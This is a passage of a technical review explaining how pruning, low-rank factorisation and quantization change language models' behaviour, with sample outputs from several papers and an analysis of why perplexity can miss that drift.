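# How compressed language models drift from their originals, and how to measure it

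## What changes inside a language model when it is compressed?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, encode what it has learned. They are numbers, usually billions of them, arranged in large matrices. Storing those matrices and multiplying by them takes a lot of memory and computation, which model compression techniques reduce. Pruning deletes weights. Low-rank factorisation replaces one large matrix with two thin ones. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision.

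The compression ratio is the share of parameters removed, so a ratio of 20% leaves 80% of them. Some papers report the share kept instead, so the ratio of 0.8 in *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) means the same amount of compression. People who compress a model usually want to replace the original without anyone noticing a difference, but the smaller model rarely behaves in exactly the same way. Any difference in behaviour between the two models counts as drift, whether or not it is an error.

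### From a context to the next token

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) writes layer l as h⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where h is the hidden state, the model's working representation of the text at each position. Each layer has an attention sub-layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, followed by a feed-forward sub-layer, which transforms each position on its own. Both add their result to the hidden state instead of overwriting it (a residual connection), which is why a model can still work after a whole layer is removed.

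After the last layer one more matrix, the output head, turns the final hidden state into logits: one raw score z for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function makes probabilities of them:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ/T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/T)

T is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates probability on the token with the highest logit, and raising it spreads probability more evenly, but the order of the tokens stays the same. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5.

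A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable one every time, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text. They attributed this to the tail, tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high. They proposed nucleus or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from that set. With p = 0.9, the toy example loses its third token, and the other two have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

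In free generation, the model adds each token it chooses to the context and runs the whole computation again. This complicates any comparison between an original and a compressed model. Once the two choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so a later disagreement may come from the altered weights or from the different context.

Teacher forcing removes that complication. The evaluator fixes a text in advance and records the model's probabilities at each position given the real preceding words, regardless of what the model would have generated. The term comes from training. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces it to Williams and Zipser in 1989 and describes the mismatch it creates between training, where the model conditions only on real text, and use, where it conditions on its own output. *Generalization in Generation*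 (2019) recounts that researchers have long associated this mismatch with early mistakes that accumulate. Using a fixed text is an advantage when comparing two models, though, because both condition on the same prefix at every position. Felicio (2026) scores original and compressed models this way for that reason in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*.

Perplexity, the most common summary of a language model's predictions, rests on teacher forcing too. For a text of N tokens it is

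PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

or, in words, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually occur. A model that gave each of them a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. As an average it can hide large changes at single positions, but it is usually the first number a compression paper reports.

### Deleting weights, channels and layers

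Pruning should remove the weights that contribute least to the output, and a weight's contribution depends on the size of its input as well as its own size. Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.2 and 0.5, whose inputs have typical sizes of 10 and 1. The smaller weight contributes about 2 to the output and the larger one about 0.5, so the larger one should be removed. The oldest approach to pruning would remove the smaller one, because it assumes that the smallest weights contribute least. Input size matters in language models because a few entries of the hidden state are about 100 times larger than the rest.

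Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built this observation into a method they named Wanda. It gives the weight between input j and output i the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the norm of input j over a small sample of text, the calibration data (128 sequences in their experiments). Within each row of the matrix, that is, among the weights that feed one output, Wanda sets the lowest-scoring fraction to zero. It leaves the surviving weights alone and needs no retraining. With half the weights at zero in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.99% to 54.21%. Pruning by size alone brought it down to 46.94%. The much larger LLaMA-2-70B barely moved, from 67.08% to 67.03%.

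Wanda is an unstructured method, so its zeros are scattered through matrices that keep their original shape. Ordinary processors take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so a speed gain requires special hardware support and usually a regular pattern, such as two zeros in every four consecutive weights. Structured pruning removes whole blocks and leaves a smaller, ordinary network. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShortOPD* that this makes it one of the easiest forms of compression to deploy.

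One such block is a channel of the feed-forward sub-layer. In LLaMA that sub-layer computes

FFN(X) = (X·W_up ⊙ σ(X·W_gate))·W_down

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The first two matrices expand the hidden state into a longer vector of intermediate values and the third projects it back. To delete one intermediate value, a pruner must delete the column that produces it in W_up, the matching column in W_gate and the row that reads it in W_down. With a hidden state of 4,096 entries that saves 12,288 weights in one stroke. Some of them may have been useful, which is the price of working in blocks.

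Whole layers are the coarsest unit. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank them by Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the hidden state that enters a layer and the one that leaves it:

BIᵢ = 1 − E[ Xᵢ·Xᵢ₊₁ / (‖Xᵢ‖ ‖Xᵢ₊₁‖) ]

A score near zero means that the layer barely changes the vector's direction. The procedure runs calibration text through the model, computes the score for every layer, and deletes the lowest-scoring layers. The next remaining layer then receives a hidden state that is slightly different from any it received in training, because the deleted layers no longer process it.

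Men and colleagues removed 10 of the 40 layers from LLaMA-2-13B. According to their paper's introduction, this lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from 55.0 to 52.2. As they removed more layers, the score dropped sharply at one point. The method is still in use, for example by Zhang and colleagues, who delete nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to remove roughly a quarter of its parameters.

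Structured pruning often comes with a repair stage. For example, *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a compressed model for Polish, combines pruning with distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate a larger model's outputs.

### Replacing a matrix with two thinner ones

Low-rank factorisation approximates a whole weight matrix W rather than deleting individual weights. It uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), W = UΣVᵀ, which writes W as a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that gives its strength. Keeping the r strongest patterns gives an approximation of rank r, and no other matrix of that rank is closer to W, a standard result that *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) takes as its starting point. The approximation can be stored as a product LR. If W has m rows and n columns, L is m by r and R is r by n, and the layer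 computes L(Rx) instead of Wx. This reduces each input x to the r numbers in Rx, and any information they don't preserve cannot affect the layer's output.

The two factors hold r(m + n) parameters and the original matrix holds mn, so factorisation saves space only if r(m + n) < mn. For a square matrix, this means the rank must be less than half the full rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, for example, has 16,777,216 weights, and each unit of rank adds 8,192 parameters to the factors. At rank 2,048, the factors are as large as the original matrix. Halving the parameter count requires a rank of 1,024, which keeps only a quarter of the patterns. *SkipCat* (2025) treats this disproportionate loss of rank as the central handicap of the approach.

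A second difficulty is that the SVD finds the closest low-rank matrix to W, but the model's behaviour depends on the product WX, where X is the inputs the layer receives. A matrix close to W can still approximate WX poorly. In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that plain SVD at a compression ratio of 20% raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 20,061. Guessing uniformly over the model's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the compressed model had little predictive ability left.

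An earlier method, ASVD, rescaled the columns of W by the typical size of their inputs before decomposing it. This helped a great deal, but Wang and colleagues give an example in which dropping a singular value of 0.1 under this scheme causes an output error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of only 0.7. Their method also accounts for correlations between inputs. It finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, decomposes WS and then undoes S. The output error on the calibration data from dropping one singular value then exactly equals that value, so dropping the smallest is provably the right choice. At the same 20% compression, their method's perplexity was 7.94.

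### LoRAP: a different treatment for each half of a layer

Li, Tang and Zhang (2024) argue in *LoRAP* that pruning and factorisation suit different parts of the network. They measured what share of a matrix's singular values is needed to retain 80% of its "energy". For the key matrix, one of the four in LLaMA's attention sub-layer, 15% sufficed, and only 5% after weighting by the inputs. The three feed-forward matrices needed between 52% and 64%, with or without weighting, because their content is spread too evenly for a small set of patterns to capture it.

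LoRAP therefore factorises attention and prunes the feed-forward part. For attention, it multiplies each column of W by the norm of its input, the same norm that Wanda uses, applies the SVD, keeps the first r components and divides the norms out again. It gives a quarter of the parameter budget to the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly one position attends to another and which compress well. The rest goes to the value and output matrices, which carry the content across. At a compression ratio of 20%, the value and output matrices stay whole and the query and key matrices each keep 60% of their parameters, which by the arithmetic above is a rank of about 1,229 out of 4,096.

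In the feed-forward layers, LoRAP combines the Wanda scores of all the weights in each channel, adds up the totals for the linked parts of the three matrices, and deletes the lowest-scoring channels, except for the bottom 1%. Li and colleagues found that keeping this 1% and deleting slightly higher-scoring channels instead lowered perplexity from 67.53 to 56.96 at 50% compression. They cite a hypothesis that small weights encode knowledge needed for harder tasks, but the experiment does not establish that this is the reason.

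There is better evidence that the feed-forward and attention parts suit different compression methods. When Li and colleagues halved only the feed-forward part, channel pruning gave a perplexity of 32.64, compared with 225.08 for their weighted SVD (lower is better). On attention alone, the weighted SVD did better, with a perplexity of 19.49 compared with 458.93 for deleting attention heads.

LoRAP does not compress the token vectors or the output head, so it has to compress the layers by slightly more than the nominal ratio (52% for a nominal 50% in the 7B model). Without retraining, LLaMA-7B's perplexity rose from 12.62 to 15.69 at a ratio of 20% and to 56.96 at 50%, while its average accuracy on seven reasoning tests fell from 63.25% to 60.53% and 47.25%, respectively. The starting perplexity is higher than the 5.68 in *SVD-LLM* for the same model, probably because Li and colleagues scored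 segments of just 128 tokens, which offer little context. Perplexities from different papers are seldom directly comparable. The paper also tests optional light fine-tuning, and its appendix includes sample texts from the compressed models with and without it.

### Capability and fidelity

Accuracy and perplexity measure capability, or how well a model does a task, and neither requires the original model. Fidelity is how closely a compressed model matches the original's behaviour, including its mistakes. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) drew a similar distinction for image classifiers, between how well a student network matches its teacher's predictions and how well it performs on new data. It found students that predicted very differently from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to compressed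 language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They reason that a compressed model is meant as a drop-in replacement, so its distance from the original matters in its own right.

A compressed model can match its original's accuracy and still behave differently. If the original answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and compression makes ten of those answers wrong and corrects ten others, the score is still 70 but twenty answers have changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 evaluations and found 145 in which the compressed model's accuracy was identical to the original's. In half of those, at least 7.2% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The most extreme case was a quantized 7B model on an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right. The paper notes that an exact tie is more likely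 to occur by chance with so few questions, but a third of the results had still changed.

How closely a compressed model matches its original can be a poor guide to how well it performs. In distilled language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement with the teacher and task performance. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Their token probabilities on grade-school mathematics problems were equally far from the original's, and nearly the same share of their next-token choices had changed. The version pruned by weight size lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8.

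## What do compressed models write as more of the model is removed?

The sample texts in LoRAP's appendix show the same models at three sizes. Li and colleagues gave each of three 7B models one opening and printed the continuations from the original and from versions with 20% and 50% of the parameters removed. By their own summary, the models write fluent sentences at low compression, but the meaning differs from the original's. At high compression, without fine-tuning, the text may be repetitive or semantically wrong. (The fine-tuned versions write fluently even at 50%.)

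### From Mars to the depths of the mind

LLaMA2-7B is the clearest example. All three of its texts begin with "People are currently exploring Mars". The perplexities come from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Parameters removed | Perplexity | How the text goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.19 | NASA's Curiosity rover, plans to send astronauts in the 2030s, the Perseverance landing of February 18, 2021 |
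| 20% | 15.02 | The Moon, the oceans and "the depths of their own minds", then a pep talk about living in an age of discovery |
| 50% | 60.89 | "Mars are currently exploring Earth", then two more sentences about people exploring the Earth |

The 20% text is grammatical and its sentences follow from one another, but it tells the reader nothing about Mars. Hardly any of its sentences are specific enough to be false. The original text names two rovers, an agency and a landing date, all of which are missing from the compressed model's version. By the third sentence, the compressed model's text has moved from space exploration to the remark that "This is an exciting time to be alive", and it ends by urging readers to get out there and start.

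Perplexity rises only a little with this change. The (geometric) average probability of the real next token drops from 8.2% in the original to 6.7% at a ratio of 20%. At 50%, it is 1.6%, and the model mostly reshuffles the words of its opening and stops after four sentences. Li and colleagues found that performance declines faster from a ratio of about 40%. For this model, perplexity was 18.58 at 30% and 30.94 at 40%. They printed no texts from that range, so the samples don't show how the writing changes when the decline speeds up.

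Their other two models show different symptoms at the same ratios. Given the opening "AI can assist people in writing", LLaMA-7B at 20% drifts to customer service and writes that AI can send a caller in a bad mood to someone "trained to handle customers in a good mood". Three sentences in a row then make the same point about developing new products. This text already contains a semantic error and some repetition, although Li and colleagues mention only a change of meaning at this ratio in their summary. At 50%, the model writes two fluent sentences and stops. The second is a quotation from an unnamed "he", as if from the middle of a news story.

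Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, wrote about a skiing trip. The original model's text describes powdered slopes and winter air. With 20% of the model removed, the text is just as fluent but brings in vaccination and asks the reader about a second dose. With 50% removed, it praises the "slopes, turns, and curves", then repeats a sentence about how much fun it was until the output ends. At 50%, the same method has produced a reversed sentence, a scrap of journalism and a repetition loop in three models with perplexities between 57 and 84.

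### An abrupt break when whole layers go

He and colleagues published an example in which failure comes with much less warning. They removed attention or feed-forward sub-layers from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and asked it how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold them to 48 friends in April and sold half as many in May. The original model works out 48 + 24 = 72. With four attention or four feed-forward sub-layers removed, the model words its answer a little differently but still reaches 72.

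With eight removed, it fails completely. The version without eight attention sub-layers begins to set up the problem, brings in somebody called Alicia, and then prints digits, symbols and what looks like a timestamp. The version without eight feed-forward sub-layers announces that it will calculate the total and then gets stuck on the words "and your". (One looping answer says nothing about how often a model loops, which takes a count over many prompts.)

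These two cuts differ greatly in size. He and colleagues give parameter counts for the same deletions in another model, Mistral-7B, which starts with 7.1 billion parameters. The attention deletion leaves 6.8 billion (about 4% fewer), and the feed-forward deletion leaves 5.7 billion (about 20% fewer). If the proportions in Qwen are at all similar, it produced character noise after losing far fewer parameters than LLaMA2-7B had lost when it wrote its pep talk. Mistral-7B performed better after losing eight attention sub-layers, still solving 36.2% of a set of grade-school problems, down from 48.4%.

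The kind of prompt probably matters too. A sum has one right answer, which a model that still works well will reach even if its wording changes. An opening about Mars has many acceptable continuations, so a small change in the probabilities can produce a different text with no visible fault. A test using only the sum would have missed the early drift that appeared with the Mars prompt.

### Low-rank models, ratio by ratio

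*Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026) includes text sampled at more closely spaced levels of compression. The researchers compressed Qwen3-8B by 10%, 20% and 30%, without fine-tuning, and asked each version "What is the responsibility of the AI assistant?" They compared SVD-LLM, the method that corrects for correlated inputs, with their own KFAC-SVD, which also accounts for how strongly an error in each output would affect the model's predictions.

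The original model treats the question as one about accountability and writes that a structured analysis will follow. With 10% removed, the KFAC-SVD model writes much the same, mentioning ethical, legal and technical responsibility and the need for a framework. The SVD-LLM model stays on the subject but misspells words ("insteas") and inserts stray symbols.

At 20%, the KFAC-SVD model writes that an assistant should be helpful and not malevolent, then raises the possibility that "the Dark Side could come into play". The SVD-LLM model repeats the question instead of answering it, then writes something like a forum post, dated March 15, 2021, by a person who needs help with a presentation.

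Once 30% of the model is removed, both texts are incoherent, although most of the individual clauses are still English. The KFAC-SVD text contains a question about which of four unnamed things is the most important, followed by a plea for help with an assignment. In the SVD-LLM text, somebody "has been given to an assistant by the creator", and the human wants the job.

At this ratio, Thoma and colleagues report that perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 9.71 for the original model to 13.97 for KFAC-SVD and 17.11 for SVD-LLM. On C4, a collection of web pages, it rose much more, from 15.52 to 45.09 and 63.09 respectively. The calibration data came from WikiText-2, which probably made the increases on that dataset smaller.

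Retraining considerably changes what compressed models write. In *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)*, Harder, Becking and colleagues (2026) printed completions from LLaMA-7B at compression ratios of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, all after light fine-tuning on about 50,000 instruction examples. They, too, compare SVD-LLM with their own method, AIR, which starts from SVD-LLM's solution and shifts the approximation error towards weights with less influence on the model's output.

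Given "The capital of France is", every version that wrote anything answered Paris. The trouble lies in what follows:

- At 20%, the SVD-LLM model calls the Eiffel Tower the tallest structure in Europe. The AIR model moves on to Washington, D.C., and gets its facts right.
- At 40%, the SVD-LLM model gives France 56 departments (there are 101). The AIR model turns to the French Revolution, again without a mistake.
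- At 60%, the SVD-LLM model calls French a "Romantic" language. The AIR model calls it "Romanoic" and the most widely spoken language in Europe.
- At 80%, the SVD-LLM model returns nothing. The AIR model writes "Paris, which is the city of Paris" and invents a program by the United States and Canada to rescue injured soldiers in the Middle East.

The output stayed sensible at higher compression with the second prompt, "The universe is", than with the first. Both models gave sensible descriptions with up to 60% removed. At 80%, the SVD-LLM model again produced nothing, while the AIR model produced the made-up word "differentities" and some letters of the alphabet.

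Harder and colleagues annotated the errors themselves, and they count a change of topic as a minor issue because books and articles also change topic. That is reasonable for judging whether the model can still write, but for fidelity, the move from Paris to Washington should count as a major error unless the original would also have made it. Their marking is also lenient in places. They call one of the 60% texts factually accurate, although it describes the Sun as "the most visible star in our solar system", which wrongly implies that the solar system has other stars.

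Compressed models can also stop early, and an empty answer is the extreme case. Harder and colleagues let TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, generate up to 1,024 tokens. The original wrote 726 on average, and a version with 40% of its parameters removed wrote 200. They noticed this while checking a claim about speed. The evaluation code for SVD-LLM counted every answer as full length, including tokens that the compressed model never wrote, so the compressed model appeared to be 2.65 times as fast as the original. It was 27% slower when only the tokens it actually wrote were counted.

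### Fluent answers at strong compression

Not every set of samples shows a decline like this. *Dobi-SVD* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025), whose method learns how many singular values to keep in each matrix, prints answers from LLaMA-7B at nominal ratios of 20%, 40% and 60%. It describes them all as fluent, coherent and relevant, which is mostly fair. None of the answers loops or turns into noise. Asked what color the sky is on a clear day, the most compressed model says that it is blue, while the original explains why it is blue, which the question didn't ask.

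On two questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the most compressed model was right where the original was wrong. The original wrote that eating watermelon seeds gives you a stomachache. The 20% model listed pica (a craving for things that are not food) as a risk, the 40% model listed vomiting, and the 60% model wrote "Watermelon seeds are edible". When asked where fortune cookies originated, the original and the 20% model answered Japan, the 40% model answered China, and the 60% model answered the United States, which matches the reference answer of San Francisco.

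Wang and colleagues speculate that removing singular values removed noise from the model. Two questions are very little evidence for this, and the answers also become shorter and vaguer, which leaves less room for error and could also explain the corrections. "Watermelon seeds are edible" is true, but it doesn't quite say what happens if you eat them. Other answers lose content as they get shorter. The universe is first described as everything that exists, made up of matter and energy and expanding, but the final description is "The universe is the world." The most compressed model's explanation of why cars need fuel only repeats that they need it. The corrected answers also count as drift, and the watermelon seed question alone got four different answers from four versions of the model.

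The ratio also needs converting, because Wang and colleagues count storage rather than parameters and store part of the two factors in 8 bits instead of 16. At their strongest setting, a square matrix keeps 40% of its full rank. Its two factors then hold 80% as many numbers as the original matrix, so a 60% cut in storage removes only 20% of the parameters. For LLaMA's feed-forward matrices, which are not square, the share removed is about 45%. The model's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 9.95 with this storage scheme and 46.18 when they actually removed 60% of the parameters. The samples appear to come from the version with the storage scheme, so they are strong evidence for combining factorisation with quantization, but weaker evidence of what a model writes after losing 60% of its parameters.

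### The usual order of failure

In these papers, the content usually changes first, while the prose stays good. False statements and loops come next, and incoherent or empty output comes last. A plausible reason is that grammar leaves few options at each step, so a modest shift in the probabilities seldom breaks it. The same shift can more easily change the content, because many subjects and details would make an acceptable next sentence. Facts probably fall in between. "Paris" stayed correct through much more removal than the number of departments did, perhaps because the training text repeats it far more often.

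The order is only a tendency. LLaMA-7B made its mistake about moods at 20%, when its text was otherwise merely different, and Qwen-2.5-7B went from a correct sum to noise with no intermediate output printed. There is also no general threshold. Larger models tolerate more compression. With LoRAP, LLaMA2-13B had a perplexity of 34.43 at 50%, close to what the 7B model reached at 40%. The misspellings at 10% in one of Thoma and colleagues' two models suggest that the method matters too. Retraining may matter most. Fine-tuning lowered the perplexity of the AIR model at 60% from 42.52 to 14.49, and that model could still write a tidy paragraph about stars and galaxies, while the untuned Qwen3-8B had lost coherence at 30%. But the two experiments used different models and prompts, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to retraining.

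### What a handful of samples can support

The five papers use thirteen prompts in total and print one output for each prompt and version of a model. The authors chose which prompts to print, and four of the five papers also recommend a method. Harder and colleagues had reason to prefer a prompt on which the rival method returns nothing, and Wang and colleagues had reason to prefer one on which compression corrects a mistake, though this doesn't make the samples misleading. The samples show that these failures happen, but not how often.

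A single output from each model is also weak evidence of a change in meaning. If the text was sampled, the original model might also have written about the oceans on a second run. A loop or a page of digits is easier to attribute to compression, because an undamaged model rarely produces either.

The original model's text has flaws too. In the LoRAP appendix, the uncompressed LLaMA-7B writes that Google's DeepDream made paintings "eerily similar" to the work of M.C. Escher, but DeepDream's pictures are known for being full of eyes and dogs' faces. In the Dobi-SVD samples, the original LLaMA-7B says "The AI assistant is a helper" twice in a row, which would look like the start of a loop if a compressed model had written it. Attributing an error to compression therefore requires the original's answers to the same prompts, and enough of them to know how often it makes errors without compression.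 Harder and colleagues printed none, so we can't tell from their samples whether the original LLaMA-7B would have given the correct number of French departments.

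## Why can perplexity look healthy when behaviour has changed?

A compressed model can have nearly the same perplexity as its original and still write different text, for four separate reasons. Perplexity seems to solve the problem of small samples, because it averages over a long text and needs no judge. Many researchers also read it as a measure of fidelity. *POP* (2026), a paper on pruning, treats a lower perplexity as a sign that the pruned model's probabilities are close to the original's, but that doesn't follow.

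### Gains and losses cancel in the average

Perplexity is based on a geometric average, so a higher probability at one position can offset a lower one at another, as Dutta and colleagues point out. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens and the evaluator scores a four-token text. The table gives the probability of the actual token at each position.

| Model | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Perplexity |
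|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Compressed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.67 |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.1296 in both rows, so the perplexities are identical. But at positions 2 and 4 the compressed model gives the other token a probability of 0.6, so greedy decoding would now choose a different token at half of the positions.

Dutta and colleagues looked for this kind of cancellation in Llama2-13B. They compared the log-probability of every token in WikiText-2 before and after four kinds of quantization. The differences were spread roughly evenly around zero, as if quantization had added symmetric noise, which averages out over a long text. To illustrate this, they added random noise to the log-probabilities of the chat version of the model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 even when the noise had a standard deviation of 5, but the share of WikiText-2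 tokens that were the model's first choice fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

This demonstration overstates the problem. After the noise is added, the probabilities no longer sum to 1, and perplexity can stay at exactly 5.70 only if they are not rescaled. A real compressed model ends in a softmax, which always rescales them. Rescaling would raise the average negative log-probability by about the KL divergence (the average log-ratio of the original probabilities to the noisy ones, weighted by the original probabilities), which Dutta and colleagues also report. By this arithmetic, perplexity would be about 7 at a standard deviation of 1 and above 1,600 at 5, so purely random damage on that scale would be easy to see in the perplexity. Dutta and colleagues offer the noise only as an analogy.

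Perplexity can stay level only if some of the changes make the tokens of the test text more likely, and calibration can have this effect. *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (2026) took its calibration data from the training part of WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on another part. At 30% compression, two models from Meta's older OPT family had lower perplexity than their originals, which the paper attributes to specialisation in that kind of text. Perplexity therefore doesn't measure distance from the original, because on such a measure no compressed model could score better than the original.

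Confidence can also pay for mistakes. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analysed a model that picks between two answers with the same confidence c every time. If it is right in a share a of cases, its perplexity is

PPL = exp( −a·log c − (1 − a)·log(1 − c) )

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.81. One that is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.75 has a perplexity of 1.75, so the model that makes more mistakes has the better perplexity. Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved it every 100 training steps. On strings as short as those in training, lower perplexity went with better performance (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate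 version had one of the worst perplexities. None of these models was compressed, but compression can also change confidence and accuracy separately.

### Only the probability of the real token counts

At each position, perplexity depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text. How the model divides the rest among other tokens has no effect. Suppose the original model gives the real token 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.6 thinly over dozens of alternatives. If the compressed model still gives the real token 0.4 but puts 0.5 on one wrong token, perplexity stays the same, but greedy decoding now picks the wrong token. Perplexity is also the same whether that wrong token is a harmless synonym or makes the sentence false.

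Perplexity can also rise while the model's first choices stay the same. If the probability of the real token in the two-token example falls from 0.6 to 0.51 at all four positions, perplexity rises to 1.96, but the real token is still the more likely of the two. Greedy decoding would produce the same text, although sampled text would change.

### Teacher forcing keeps the model's mistakes out of the context

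During a perplexity test, a bad prediction costs the model only one position, whereas in free generation it may lead to others.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) sets bounds on how much error a model accumulates as it generates text. If ε is the model's average error per token on real text, its total error over T generated tokens lies between Tε, when mistakes do not compound, and T²ε, when they compound as badly as possible. Perplexity reflects only ε, so it doesn't show where a model falls between those bounds. In the paper's experiment, a small GPT-2 model continued 20,000 openings from Wikipedia for up to 512 tokens, with a fine-tuned GPT-2 standing in for an ideal model. Total error was 61% higher with greedy decoding than it would have been without compounding, and 39% higher with ordinary sampling. Both increases are substantial, but they leave the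 total error far below the upper bound.

Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared continuations of real text with continuations of the model's own text. They found some loss of quality when the model continued its own text, but the loss was limited and did not seem to grow as the text went on.

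Both studies used uncompressed models. Compression can cause a more obvious failure that teacher forcing also conceals, which is that the model doesn't stop. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, tested compressed models on financial questions with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The original models typically reached the limit on fewer than 4% of questions, and the most damaged pruned model reached it on about 45%. Its overlong answers repeated themselves or wandered off without a conclusion. A fixed test text can't reveal this, because its length doesn't depend on the model. (Nor would a high loss necessarily give a loop away, since repeated text is easy to predict.)

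### Few tokens decide a fact or a sum

Suppose the original model predicts a date in a 1,000-token article with a probability of 0.9, and the compressed model predicts it with a probability of 0.01. If the probabilities of all the other tokens are unchanged, the average negative log-probability rises by log(90)/1,000, or 0.0045, which raises a perplexity of 10 to only 10.05. But anyone who asks the compressed model for the date will probably get a wrong answer.

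Veličković and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for copying a string of bits. Their result covers transformers with most of the common position encodings. If such a model copies arbitrarily long strings of some pattern with complete certainty, it miscopies some long strings that differ from these by a single bit. As the strings get longer, the perplexity of the failed copies approaches 1, the best possible value, because one wrong bit counts for less and less.

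Generic test text makes the dilution worse. Wikipedia articles contain plenty of names and dates, but far more other words, many of which are predictable from grammar or earlier sentences. Worked calculations are rare, so a model could lose much of its arithmetic ability with little effect on its WikiText perplexity.

### Facts, instructions and calculations

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, assembled a benchmark called LLM-KICK to look for damage that doesn't show up in perplexity. They pruned Vicuna chat models without retraining, either by weight size, with Wanda, or with SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. They also tried quantization. A compressed model counted as matching the original on a task if its score dropped by no more than 5%.

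Perplexity did not change significantly until 45–60% of the weights were zero (45–60% sparsity). Factual knowledge declined much earlier. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, models pruned with several methods still matched the original at 20–25% sparsity, but none did at 30–35%. In open-ended conversation judged by GPT-4, pruned models matched the original only up to about 25% sparsity. Models pruned in regular N:M patterns, such as two zeros in every four weights, did not match the original on any of these tasks, and some of their factual scores fell by half or more.

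Other abilities survived more pruning. When the prompt included documents containing the answer, Vicuna-7B matched its original up to about 40% sparsity and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Summaries of news articles also remained good, though less so for long articles. Pruning seems to damage a model's recall of stored facts before its use of text in the prompt. This would help explain the flat perplexity, because a model that still uses context well can predict most of the words in an article.

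However, unsuitable test text can't be the whole explanation. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance* (Khanal and Capone, 2024) measured perplexity and task scores on the same 5,000 instruction samples, after using two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, to set half the weights in LLaMA-2-7B to zero. With SparseGPT, perplexity rose by 1.4%, from 2.67 to 2.71, while the number of answers that exactly matched the reference fell by 65%. With Wanda, perplexity rose by 6.5% and exact matches fell by 84%.

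The falls in exact matches look larger than they are because even the original model matched the reference in only 121 answers (2.42%), compared with 42 for SparseGPT and 19 for Wanda. Word overlap is better evidence here, and it fell by 34% for SparseGPT and 44% for Wanda. Pruning by weight size gave by far the worst perplexity, 6.70, yet this model produced 30 exact matches, more than the Wanda model. Its word overlap was the lowest of the three, as its perplexity would suggest. Khanal and Capone recommend measuring the distance between the original and compressed models' output distributions instead. By that measure, SparseGPT changed the model more than Wanda did at sparsities up to 50%, although SparseGPT had better task scores at 50%.

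Ye and colleagues looked at different kinds of task separately. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways, using WikiText for calibration when a method needed it, and tested the compressed models on ten financial tasks. The averages below cover five of the six classification tasks and leave out predicting stock movements, where every model was close to guessing. The other four tasks are mostly questions that require calculations from reports and tables. The original model's perplexity was 7.22.

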